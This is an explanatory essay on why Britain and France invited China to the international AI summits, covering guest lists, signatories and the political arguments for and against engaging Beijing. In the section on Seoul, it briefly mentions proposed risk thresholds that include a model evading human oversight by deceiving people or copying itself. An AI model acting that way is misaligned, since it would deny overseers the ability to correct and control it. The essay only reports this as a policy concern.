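# Why Britain and France invited China to their AI summits

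## The AI summits and China's place in them

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The next is due in Geneva in June 2027. The Bletchley meeting dealt mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, and the serious harm that could result from misusing them or losing control of them. Later hosts gave more attention to investment, jobs, energy and access for poorer countries.

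China took part in all four summits, each time at the host's invitation. The series has no founding treaty or fixed membership, so the host decides whom to invite and how many. Britain kept its list short. UKTN (2023), citing the startup publication Sifted, reported that by 7 September 2023 only six of the EU's 27 member states had been invited: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated the day before the opening, includes the same six and no other EU country, although the European Commission also attended. China therefore had a seat at Bletchley Park while Poland, a NATO ally, did not.

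### Forums on AI before Bletchley Park

An invitation to China was news in 2023 because the forums where Britain and its allies worked on AI did not include China. The newest was the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) started in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. China is not in the G7 and took no part in writing either text.

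China is also not a member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy market democracies that adopted principles on AI in May 2019. As a G20 member, however, China accepted principles drawn from them a month later. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a body for joint research and advice that grew out of a Canadian and French initiative, began work in 2020. By 2023 it had 29 members, including the EU, India, Brazil, Senegal and Türkiye, but not China.

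China did belong to two United Nations agencies that worked on AI. These were UNESCO, whose member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the International Telecommunication Union, which works on technical standards. But both agencies include nearly every country, and their work on AI concerned ethics, development and standards much more than the dangers of the newest models. American and Chinese officials had no small multilateral forum for discussing frontier AI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, created one, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to engage every leading AI power. His government also invited the OECD, GPAI and the Council of Europe, none of which has China as a member, and they attended the same event as the Chinese government.

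### Two meanings of "inclusive"

People who call a summit inclusive may mean that it engages China or that it has broad participation. Engaging China means inviting it because it is a leading AI power, however many other countries attend. Broad participation means inviting many countries, including those that build no frontier AI. The reasons for each differ. A government that fears an accident with a very powerful model has reason to want China present, but much less reason to want a hundred other delegations. If a government instead fears that a few rich countries will write the rules for everyone, it wants many countries there and invites China as one of them.

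China attended the Bletchley Park summit, but Britain deliberately kept the guest list small. Attendance was capped at 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Those figures are rounded. The official list has 28 governments, including Britain, and 120 entries once companies, universities, charities and international organisations are counted. The British press release, as reprinted by the news site NEN, promised a "small, but focused group". Another version, the UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one* (2023), described the guests as "leading AI nations" and named China in the first line of its summary. That description was somewhat generous, since Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines also came and none of them builds frontier models.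 Their presence gave the list at least a token geographical spread.

Part of France's aim for the Paris summit was to attract broad participation. CSIS reports that more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, including several dozen heads of state, and that the summit's size made consensus much harder to reach.

Some AI initiatives have been the opposite of Bletchley, with a broad range of countries but not China. GPAI is one. Another is an agreement from Seoul, which ministers from Kenya, Rwanda, Indonesia, Chile and 23 other countries signed but China did not. Its title contains the word "inclusivity", which in texts of this kind mostly refers to spreading the benefits of AI. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) pairs "inclusive AI" with "bridging the digital divide", and the Paris statement similarly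 emphasises help for developing countries. A government can sincerely promise inclusive AI in that sense without having any view on whether Chinese officials should take part in the talks.

### Invitation, attendance, closed sessions and signature

Much of the argument over China and the summits concerns four events that are easy to confuse: the host invites China, China sends a delegate, the delegate is admitted to the restricted sessions, and China endorses the final text. Any later step can fail after the earlier ones have succeeded.

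The host alone decides whom to invite, and the invitation itself sends a political message. *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025) treated New Delhi's formal invitation as a sign that ties between the two countries were easing after recent friction, months before anyone knew whom Beijing would send.

The rank of the officials China sent to the summits has varied. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, went to Bletchley Park, and Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier, who ranks well above a vice minister, went to Paris. In New Delhi the Chinese speaker at the plenary was again a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, according to I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University. The institute also had an expert in one of the working groups, who made recommendations on the summit's final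 documents. In *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, however, a participant described Chinese participation in New Delhi as "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. The most likely explanation is that officials came but few Chinese companies and researchers did, so the rank of officials is only a partial measure of a country's presence. At Bletchley Park, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were listed as participants alongside the Chinese government.

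Closed sessions are the least visible step. On the second day at Bletchley Park, Sunak met a smaller group of like-minded countries, Britain's term for its allies and partners, without China. Seoul had a similar division. The UK government's programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) scheduled a leaders' session for the first day, at which a few of the participants were to report on how they were keeping the commitments made at Bletchley Park. The second day was for ministers, with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Yang (2024) reported for China Daily, in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, that the leaders met by video and the ministers in person. To judge by the names in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders' group consisted of the Hiroshima group (the G7 and the EU)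 plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore.

None of the four summits produced a treaty, and a government that signs a summit text is only adding its name to a non-binding statement. The Bletchley Declaration ends with a list headed "The countries represented were", the Paris statement lists "signatories", and Indian officials spoke of countries "endorsing" the New Delhi text. New Zealand was on the attendee list for Bletchley Park but joined the declaration only on 23 October 2024. Chile was named in the declaration from the start, although it was not on the list of confirmed attendees.

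| Summit | Dates | Hosts | Size | China's delegate | Main government text | China signed? | US signed? | UK signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | UK | 28 governments and the European Commission; about 100 people | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 20 governments on the participants list; 30 countries in the ministers' programme | No delegate's name on the official list | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Neither | Both | Both |
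| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Over 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | About 118 countries | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

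The row for Seoul needs the most care because the summit produced separate texts for leaders and ministers. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on 21 May, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement the next day. CSIS counts only the leaders' text when it gives Seoul 11 signatories, "mostly from the West".

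China's absence from the ministers' text is more telling than its absence from the leaders' text, which is unremarkable given who was in that session. The UK government's participants list for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes 20 governments, and all of them except China signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Eight other countries, including Mexico, Kenya and the Netherlands, signed the statement but are not on the list, which suggests that the list is incomplete. Seoul is still the clearest case in the series of China attending a summit and leaving without signing. Neither document indicates whether Beijing refused the text or the hosts never expected it to sign.

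### How many signed in Paris and New Delhi

Reported counts of the Paris statement's signatories range from 58 to more than 70, almost entirely because they differ in what they include. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58, the number of countries. Adding the EU and the African Union Commission makes 60, the number listed in the copy on the Canadian prime minister's website, issued in the name of the AI Action Summit (2025). The French president's office lists the same 60 in its French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025).

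The English version of the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered entries. Fifty-eight are for countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries, and it leaves out Cambodia. The other 15 entries are organisations, including the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. CSIS gives a total of 61 "countries and regional blocs", one more than in the French and Canadian lists. Despite these discrepancies, every version of the list includes China and omits the United States and Britain, although both of those governments attended the summit.

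Paris was the broader meeting, but a good part of the growth came from other EU countries. All 27 EU member states signed in Paris, compared with six for the Bletchley Declaration, and they make up nearly half of the countries among the 58 signatories. African signatories rose from three to seven.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, the figure usually given, had adopted the declaration, including the United States and China.

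Britain is also on the list, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), which drew on the official release. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two international organisations in the total. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). About 118 countries had taken part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), though the 81 in its headline does not match the 88 in its text.

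Excluding organisations and countries that joined later, 28 countries signed the text at Bletchley Park, 27 the ministers' statement in Seoul, 58 the statement in Paris and 86 the declaration in New Delhi. The United States, China and Britain all signed the Bletchley Park and New Delhi texts, but at least one of them was missing from each of the Seoul and Paris statements.

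## The British case: a safety summit needs every leading AI power

In September 2023 James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed that Britain had invited China to Bletchley Park. He said Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", HuffPost UK reported. The confirmation came at an awkward time, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, an allegation he denied. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat, while the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge".

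Sunak made the case at more length on 26 October, a week before the summit, in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Taken together with Cleverly's statement, it runs roughly like this:

1. The gravest risks of AI cross borders, so Britain cannot deal with them alone.
2. China is one of the world's leading AI powers.
3. A safety strategy without China therefore leaves part of the risk untouched.
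4. Governments cannot work together on the risks until they agree what the risks are, so a summit should seek that agreement first.

The claim about borders is easiest to defend for the dangers Sunak stressed. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases people could lose control of it altogether. A pathogen designed with a model's help in one country can kill people in another. The claim is weaker for harms such as biased benefits decisions, which a national regulator can handle, but those were not the summit's main focus.

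In 2023, Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University professor who studies Chinese technology, called the United States and China the two major players in frontier models (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). But he also said that ErnieBot, the Chinese company Baidu's equivalent of ChatGPT, was behind, and that ChatGPT sometimes beat it even on prompts in Chinese. Chinese companies were investing heavily to catch up, and the British argument required only a fair chance that they would build dangerous models before long, not that they had already matched American ones.

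On the third step, Cleverly went further than Sunak by saying that excluding China would leave the public unsafe. Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading powers, which allows for the attempt to fail. Neither claim is enough to show that China belonged at a summit. Britain could have approached Beijing privately, with less ceremony and less to criticise, but that would not have put American and Chinese officials in the same room.

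Finally, Britain was asking little of China. Sunak wanted the first international statement on the nature of the risks, and a global expert panel to keep the science up to date. Signing a statement about the risks would not require a government to hand over models, admit inspectors or limit what its companies build.

Britain also had a more self-interested reason to invite China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that Sunak wanted Britain to lead in AI governance and that several G7 leaders were going to miss the summit. Chinese attendance would make the event more important.

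### The case against the invitation

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to reconsider inviting China. City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quoted her letter. She argued that Beijing regards AI as a means of state control and has used technology to help oppress millions of people. She also argued that Britain was right to decide in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks, and that the same reasoning should have applied to the guest list. Given China's attitude to international law, she added, "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit.

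Some evidence supported her view. Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China was doing cutting-edge work in computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, somewhat contrary to the values it endorses in international agreements.

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, objected to inviting China regardless of what it might sign. He had said that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", and *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that he accused the government of a stance that "smells of appeasement".

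The two objections are stronger together. If Beijing does not intend to keep its word, it gives up nothing by signing and still gains the standing that comes with a seat among the leading powers. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. He also thought that joining safety talks might give China time to work on its own AI.

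Although he wanted a tougher China policy, the Conservative MP Bob Seely told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation to China was broadly good news. He saw a risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he thought shutting it out before the conversation had started would be worse.

Truss's complaint about broken promises mostly does not apply to a summit that seeks only a shared description of risks, because signatories promise nothing. If China agrees that AI could help someone make a biological weapon and then does nothing about it, Britain has lost very little, and its own safety work goes on as before. But signing a statement that requires so little reveals little about what the signatory believes. Sunak also meant to go beyond description. His "ultimate goal", in the same speech, was a more international approach in which partners make sure that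 AI systems are safe before release. That would require governments to rely on each other's good faith, so his modest first aim only postponed Truss's objection.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gave a better answer, arguing that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without good relations. His example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both backed during the Cold War. But that treaty relies on international inspectors to check the states that have renounced nuclear weapons, and governments in 2023 had no comparable way to check what an AI company was training. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) urged Britain and China to fund research into ways of doing this.

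The modest aim does not answer Duncan Smith's objection that receiving a Chinese vice minister makes Britain look weak. That is a judgement about appearances and is hard to test. The way the government presented the second day suggests that it did worry about appearances.

### What China signed, and what Wu Zhaohui said

The governments had settled the Bletchley Declaration before the discussions began. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, told the delegates in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* that it had come out that morning, after much work by their governments. China's agreement therefore came more from the preparations for the summit than from anything its delegates heard there.

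In the text, which the UK government published, the signatories warn that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional." They say this could happen if people misuse a model on purpose or if a model fails to act as humans intend. They worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and add that advanced systems may amplify disinformation. They also acknowledge that the dangers are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

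The passages on cooperation are much less demanding. The signatories agree that many AI risks are international and that countries can best address them together. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in their own countries, accepting that these policies may differ with national circumstances and laws. "Where appropriate" and "as appropriate" together occur five times.

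In her speech, Donelan cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as proof that governments can act fast on a global danger. The Protocol is binding, unlike the declaration, so the comparison made the declaration look stronger than it was. Sunak had his international statement, but the Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported that the countries had agreed to focus on identifying shared risks and had not yet identified them in detail.

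Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister, spoke at the opening session. Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that he said China was willing to talk to all sides about AI safety and to help build an international mechanism for governing AI. He also said that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and called for AI technology to be publicly available on open-source terms. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) that his delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier, and asked for more representation of developing countries.

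Drexel took Wu's remark about equal rights as an allusion to American controls on exports of advanced chips, which the United States had tightened on 17 October. He also noted that China benefits from the open release of models, which some people in the West had begun to think dangerous. Wu was certainly airing China's grievances, as most governments air theirs at summits. But the declaration does not mention export controls or open-source models, so Britain does not appear to have made concessions on either to get China's signature.

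Sunak claimed vindication at the close of the summit, in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He recalled that some people had said Britain should not even invite China, and others that it could never get an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," he said. China's signature proved the second group wrong, but it did not settle Truss's doubt that China would keep an agreement. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, judged that Sunak appeared to have ridden out the controversy.

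### The second day at Bletchley Park

Cleverly had already hinted at limits in his September statement. He said Britain's approach was to protect its institutions, align with partners and engage China where that served the national interest. At Bletchley Park, Britain engaged China on the first day and used most of the second to align with partners.

Forrest and Devlin reported a week before the summit that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, was less definite on 1 November. He told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries working together, "so it might not be appropriate for China to ...". Dowden had also made the Huawei decision that Truss praised.

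The next day Sunak announced that like-minded governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before their release. He said that until then only the companies themselves had tested them. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues, also reporting for Reuters, named the United States, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia as taking part in the talks with Britain. China was not among them. When a reporter asked why Britain had not invited China to discuss testing, Sunak replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit. He said he had wanted China to attend, engage and sign the declaration, and that it had done so.

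There are good reasons to keep a rival out of safety testing. Testers examine what an unreleased model can do, including anything dangerous, and how well its safeguards hold. Singer, who thought it was right to invite China to Bletchley Park, still warned that technical exchanges on safety could inadvertently improve China's AI.

Even so, excluding China from the testing agreement fits poorly with the argument for inviting it to the summit. If Chinese models are part of the danger, an agreement without China does nothing about them. Britain included China in describing the problem but not in the first practical step towards solving it. That order may be sensible, but it means Sunak's "serious strategy" engaged China only on the part that required the least trust.

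On 3 November, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that, according to the Chinese science ministry, Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the summit's second day, although Britain had not listed China among the participants. Wu had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. The Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British and would not say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. Reuters mentioned several possible reasons for the secrecy, including a British wish to present a united front and Wu's junior rank.

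It is not certain which meeting Wu attended. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, placed him in the closed-door meetings of government leaders and thought his presence necessary, given China's influence in AI. But Forrest and Devlin described a plan for the day in which Sunak would convene a small group while Donelan led meetings of ministers. Wu most likely sat with the ministers. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) supports this reading, since it describes Seoul as following Bletchley Park's pattern of inviting China only to the ministerial meeting. Both governments could then have been telling the truth, Britain about Sunak's like-minded group and China about Wu. Criticism at home probably explains the silence better than security does, because a photograph of Wu would have revealed no secrets.

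### China at the Seoul summit

The hosts in Seoul openly divided the summit in the same way. They did not invite China to the leaders' session, but Beijing confirmed beforehand that a senior official would join the ministers, The Korea Times reported.

The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex on AI safety science, which stated their intent to cooperate through AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In the UK government's text, the leaders refer back to the testing session at Bletchley Park. The ten countries and the EU behind the text are the same governments that held the testing talks there. Six months after Bletchley Park, this like-minded group had its own programme, which did not include China.

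Chinese officials did attend the ministers' session in person, and the participants list includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. According to the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China engaged in the safety discussions and Britain looked forward to its continued engagement. Neither the press release nor *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) explains why China stayed out of the ministers' statement, and the British and Chinese governments do not seem to have explained it since.

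One possible reason is that the signatories went beyond describing risks and agreed to develop shared thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples were a model that gives meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They wanted proposals ready for the French summit. Beijing may have been willing to describe dangers but not to set thresholds with the United States and its allies. If so, that weakens Sunak's idea that a shared description of the risks would lead to joint action.

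Another possibility is that China had too little say in the drafting, after the hosts had not invited it to the first day. The signatories went beyond Western allies and included India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Without an explanation from Beijing or the hosts, there is no good way to choose between these readings.

### British policy since July 2024

Labour took office in July 2024 and began an audit of Britain's relationship with China. When the new foreign secretary, David Lammy, went to Beijing that October, Singer urged him to raise AI safety as one of the few subjects on which the two countries' security interests aligned. Besides research on verification, he proposed agreements on preparing for emergencies and a framework to stop development of models above certain levels of risk. He wanted to exclude other AI matters from the talks, such as China's rule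 that AI-generated content must reflect socialist values, which he saw as incompatible with free expression. These were a think tank's recommendations, not government policy.

Keir Starmer, whose government had declined to sign the Paris statement, went to Beijing in January 2026, the first British prime minister to visit China since 2018. He brought nearly 60 businesses and cultural organisations. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026), both leaders committed to a "consistent, long-term, and strategic partnership". *Beyond differences*, by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported that Xi proposed joint research and industrial applications in AI, biosciences and renewable energy. His offer of joint development differed from Sunak's invitation to China, which was to discuss the dangers of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China in Europe*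 (2026) valued the results of the visit at $2.2 billion in export deals and $2.3 billion in market access, and listed AI among the sectors covered, along with cars, clean energy, finance and pharmaceuticals.

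## The French case: wide participation and a role between Washington and Beijing

France publicly settled China's attendance nine months before its summit. During Xi Jinping's state visit to France in May 2024, he and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. In one of the declaration's ten points, China said it was willing to take part in the 2025 summit and help prepare it, according to the Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024). China in turn invited France to a high-level meeting at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

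The two presidents also agreed that the risks of AI require international governance, and that cooperation should rely on work at the United Nations. They promised to help developing countries deal with cyber threats and the digital divide. China Daily reported that they described the opportunities and risks of AI as global. Sunak had started from the same view, but he wanted a small meeting about frontier AI, while Macron and Xi were talking about AI in general. Two weeks later in Seoul, China did not join the ministers' statement on severe risks. Beijing may have found the French agenda easier to accept.

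### Why France wanted a hundred countries

The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* gives the fullest statement of France's reasons. It opens with an editorial by Macron and an introduction by Anne Bouverot, his special envoy for the summit. The summit's organisers counted seven countries, including France, that took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 that took part in none. They complained that parallel efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process and the Bletchley Park summit had created a landscape that was "often insufficiently inclusive", with frameworks that sometimes competed.

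The French argument for wide participation concerns both who makes decisions about AI and who benefits from it. Bouverot wrote that people consulted around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI services and wanted a say in how AI is designed and governed. The organisers added that open processes make decisions better informed and more legitimate. They also warned that a few private companies were coming to control the technology, which would widen inequality and threaten the sovereignty of countries with no leverage over it. Unlike Sunak's argument for his summit, these arguments would still hold if frontier models turned out to be perfectly safe.

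The agenda followed from these aims. A government without an AI industry has little to add to a discussion of how to test frontier models, but it has an interest in jobs, energy and whether AI works well in its languages. France divided the preparations into five tracks: innovation and culture, the future of work, trusted AI, public interest AI, and global governance. Safety came under trusted AI, together with cybersecurity, disinformation and discrimination. Public interest AI meant datasets, open-source tools and training that any country could use, and the organisers presented it as a response to demand from emerging and developing countries. They also cited forecasts that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023.

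France also involved many more people in the preparations than Britain had invited to Bletchley Park. More than 700 joined the working groups, and a steering committee with representatives of about 40 countries and international institutions met five times. India, the co-chair, belonged to the steering committee and all five working groups.

The move away from Bletchley Park's subject was deliberate. At the opening, Bouverot said it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI" (Xinhua, *AI action summit opens in Paris*, 2025). She did not say what she counted as science fiction, but the remark fits awkwardly with the Bletchley Declaration, in which France had joined a warning of catastrophic harm only 15 months earlier.

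A wide agenda also suited the host. *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the speech that closed the first day, was largely a pitch to investors, which would have been out of place at a summit devoted to the dangers of AI. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France and told investors to "plug, baby, plug," pointing out that the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before and so had plenty of nuclear power for data centres.

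### Why France wanted China

The argument about excluded countries does not cover China. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of one of the initiatives the organisers named, so it can hardly be among the 119. It also has a large AI industry and does not need a French summit to gain access to the technology. France therefore needed another reason for inviting China, but no French official appears to have stated one directly, as Cleverly and Sunak did for Britain, and there are only passing remarks to go on.

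In the AI Action Summit press kit, the organisers promised a dialogue with many countries, "including the United States, China, the major emerging countries" and partners from every continent. They listed China next to the United States and separately from the emerging countries, which suggests that they saw it as an AI power. That view was easier to defend by February 2025 than it had been in 2023. NBC News' *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe* noted that the Chinese startup DeepSeek had rattled markets weeks earlier with a sophisticated model built at a fraction of the cost of Silicon Valley's.

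The organisers also wrote that AI "knows no borders" and that all international leaders should be able to discuss all the concerns it raises. This principle applies to every country, so inviting China needs no special justification.

Macron came closest to explaining the invitation in his speech to the investors. He said that he and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, believed in working together "in an open world, whatever the geopolitics will be", and that this meant working with the United States, China, India and everyone else. He added that many Chinese guests were in the room. This is an argument for keeping trade and contacts open with China, not an argument about safety. The openness had limits, as he also urged European companies to buy European AI.

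Macron probably also wanted France to avoid depending on either the United States or China. In his editorial for the press kit he called the future of AI a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence". On 10 February he met Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, Xi's special representative. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), Macron thanked Xi for sending an envoy, reaffirmed that France upholds strategic autonomy and said he was willing to strengthen cooperation with China. Chinese state media select which remarks by foreign leaders to publish, and Beijing welcomes French distance from Washington, but the remark about autonomy is consistent with Macron's own editorial. France co-chaired the summit with India, and both the American vice president and Zhang attended. This fits the role Macron wanted for France, although France never gave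 it as the reason for inviting China.

France was less embarrassed than Britain about hosting China. Wu Zhaohui was missing from the group photograph at Bletchley Park, while Zhang posed with the heads of state and government in Paris.

### What the Paris statement asks of its signatories

The Paris statement commits its signatories to very little. In the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they affirm six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical and safe; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; sustainability; and international coordination. A few concrete projects follow:

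- A platform and incubator for public interest AI, which its "founding members" had launched. Signing the statement does not make a country a member.
- A network of observatories to study how AI affects work.
- An observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, which the signatories "welcome".

They also reaffirm a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel at the UN. The General Assembly had already adopted both ideas in its Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

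Safety takes up one short paragraph. The signatories praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Some of the statement's language was not an obvious fit for China, which endorsed "human rights based" AI and a paragraph acknowledging the work of the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, none of which it belongs to. Other passages suited it well. The signatories favour open AI models, provided they comply with each country's own framework, and stress help for developing countries. They also list the 2025 World AI Conference, the Shanghai event to which Xi had invited France the year before, among the next milestones for following up on their commitments. The statement does not mention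 China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Zhang promoted the initiative in his speech instead. According to Xinhua, he said China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI, and he called for AI to be developed for good and its benefits spread more widely. He also invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. According to Fortune (2025), he said Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI, while Chinese officials attacked Western limits on access to the technology. Wu had made much the same points at Bletchley Park, but China had also signed a warning about frontier AI there.

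### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The British government said the statement did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with national security. Both complaints are fair. The signatories call for dialogue and coordination but do not specify which body should do what, and a footnote in the French version published by the Gendarmerie nationale limits the statement to civilian uses of AI.

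According to the same footnote, the earlier summits also had this limit, so Britain had accepted it before. But the Bletchley Declaration covered cybersecurity and biotechnology, where misuse of a civilian model can threaten national security, and the Paris statement omits both. Britain was probably objecting more to that omission than to the absence of weapons systems.

NBC News reported that the White House did not immediately explain why it had declined to sign. The nearest thing to an explanation is the vice president's speech to the summit on 11 February, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act for policing what people may read and the data protection regulation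 for burdening small firms with compliance costs, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the public or the company would benefit.

He then turned to "hostile foreign adversaries", without naming any, though few listeners can have doubted that he meant China. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. The United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. He told his "international friends" that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term". His examples were cheap, subsidised CCTV and 5G equipment, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

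This answered Macron's commercial openness more than his guest list. A country that buys its mobile network from a Chinese company may depend on that company for years, but inviting a Chinese vice premier to a summit creates no dependence. Vance himself spoke at a summit that Zhang attended. Most of his speech was about regulation, where his targets were European. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI.

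Neither the United States nor Britain gave China's presence or signature as a reason for refusing to sign in Paris. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration with China, and both signed with it again in New Delhi a year after Paris, so China's signature was probably not the obstacle. The American refusal was still useful to Beijing. China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought it had made China's own governance initiative more relevant.

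### From Beijing to Evian

Macron continued to court China after the summit. He made a state visit there in December 2025, and the two governments issued a statement on global governance, which the Chinese foreign ministry published as *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025). In it, France "attaches importance to and appreciates" China's Global Governance Initiative, a general proposal about international institutions that is separate from China's proposal on AI. The two countries also support more representation for developing countries "in all governance platforms", which extends the Paris argument for broad participation beyond AI. The statement mentions AI only when it refers back to the declaration of May 2024.

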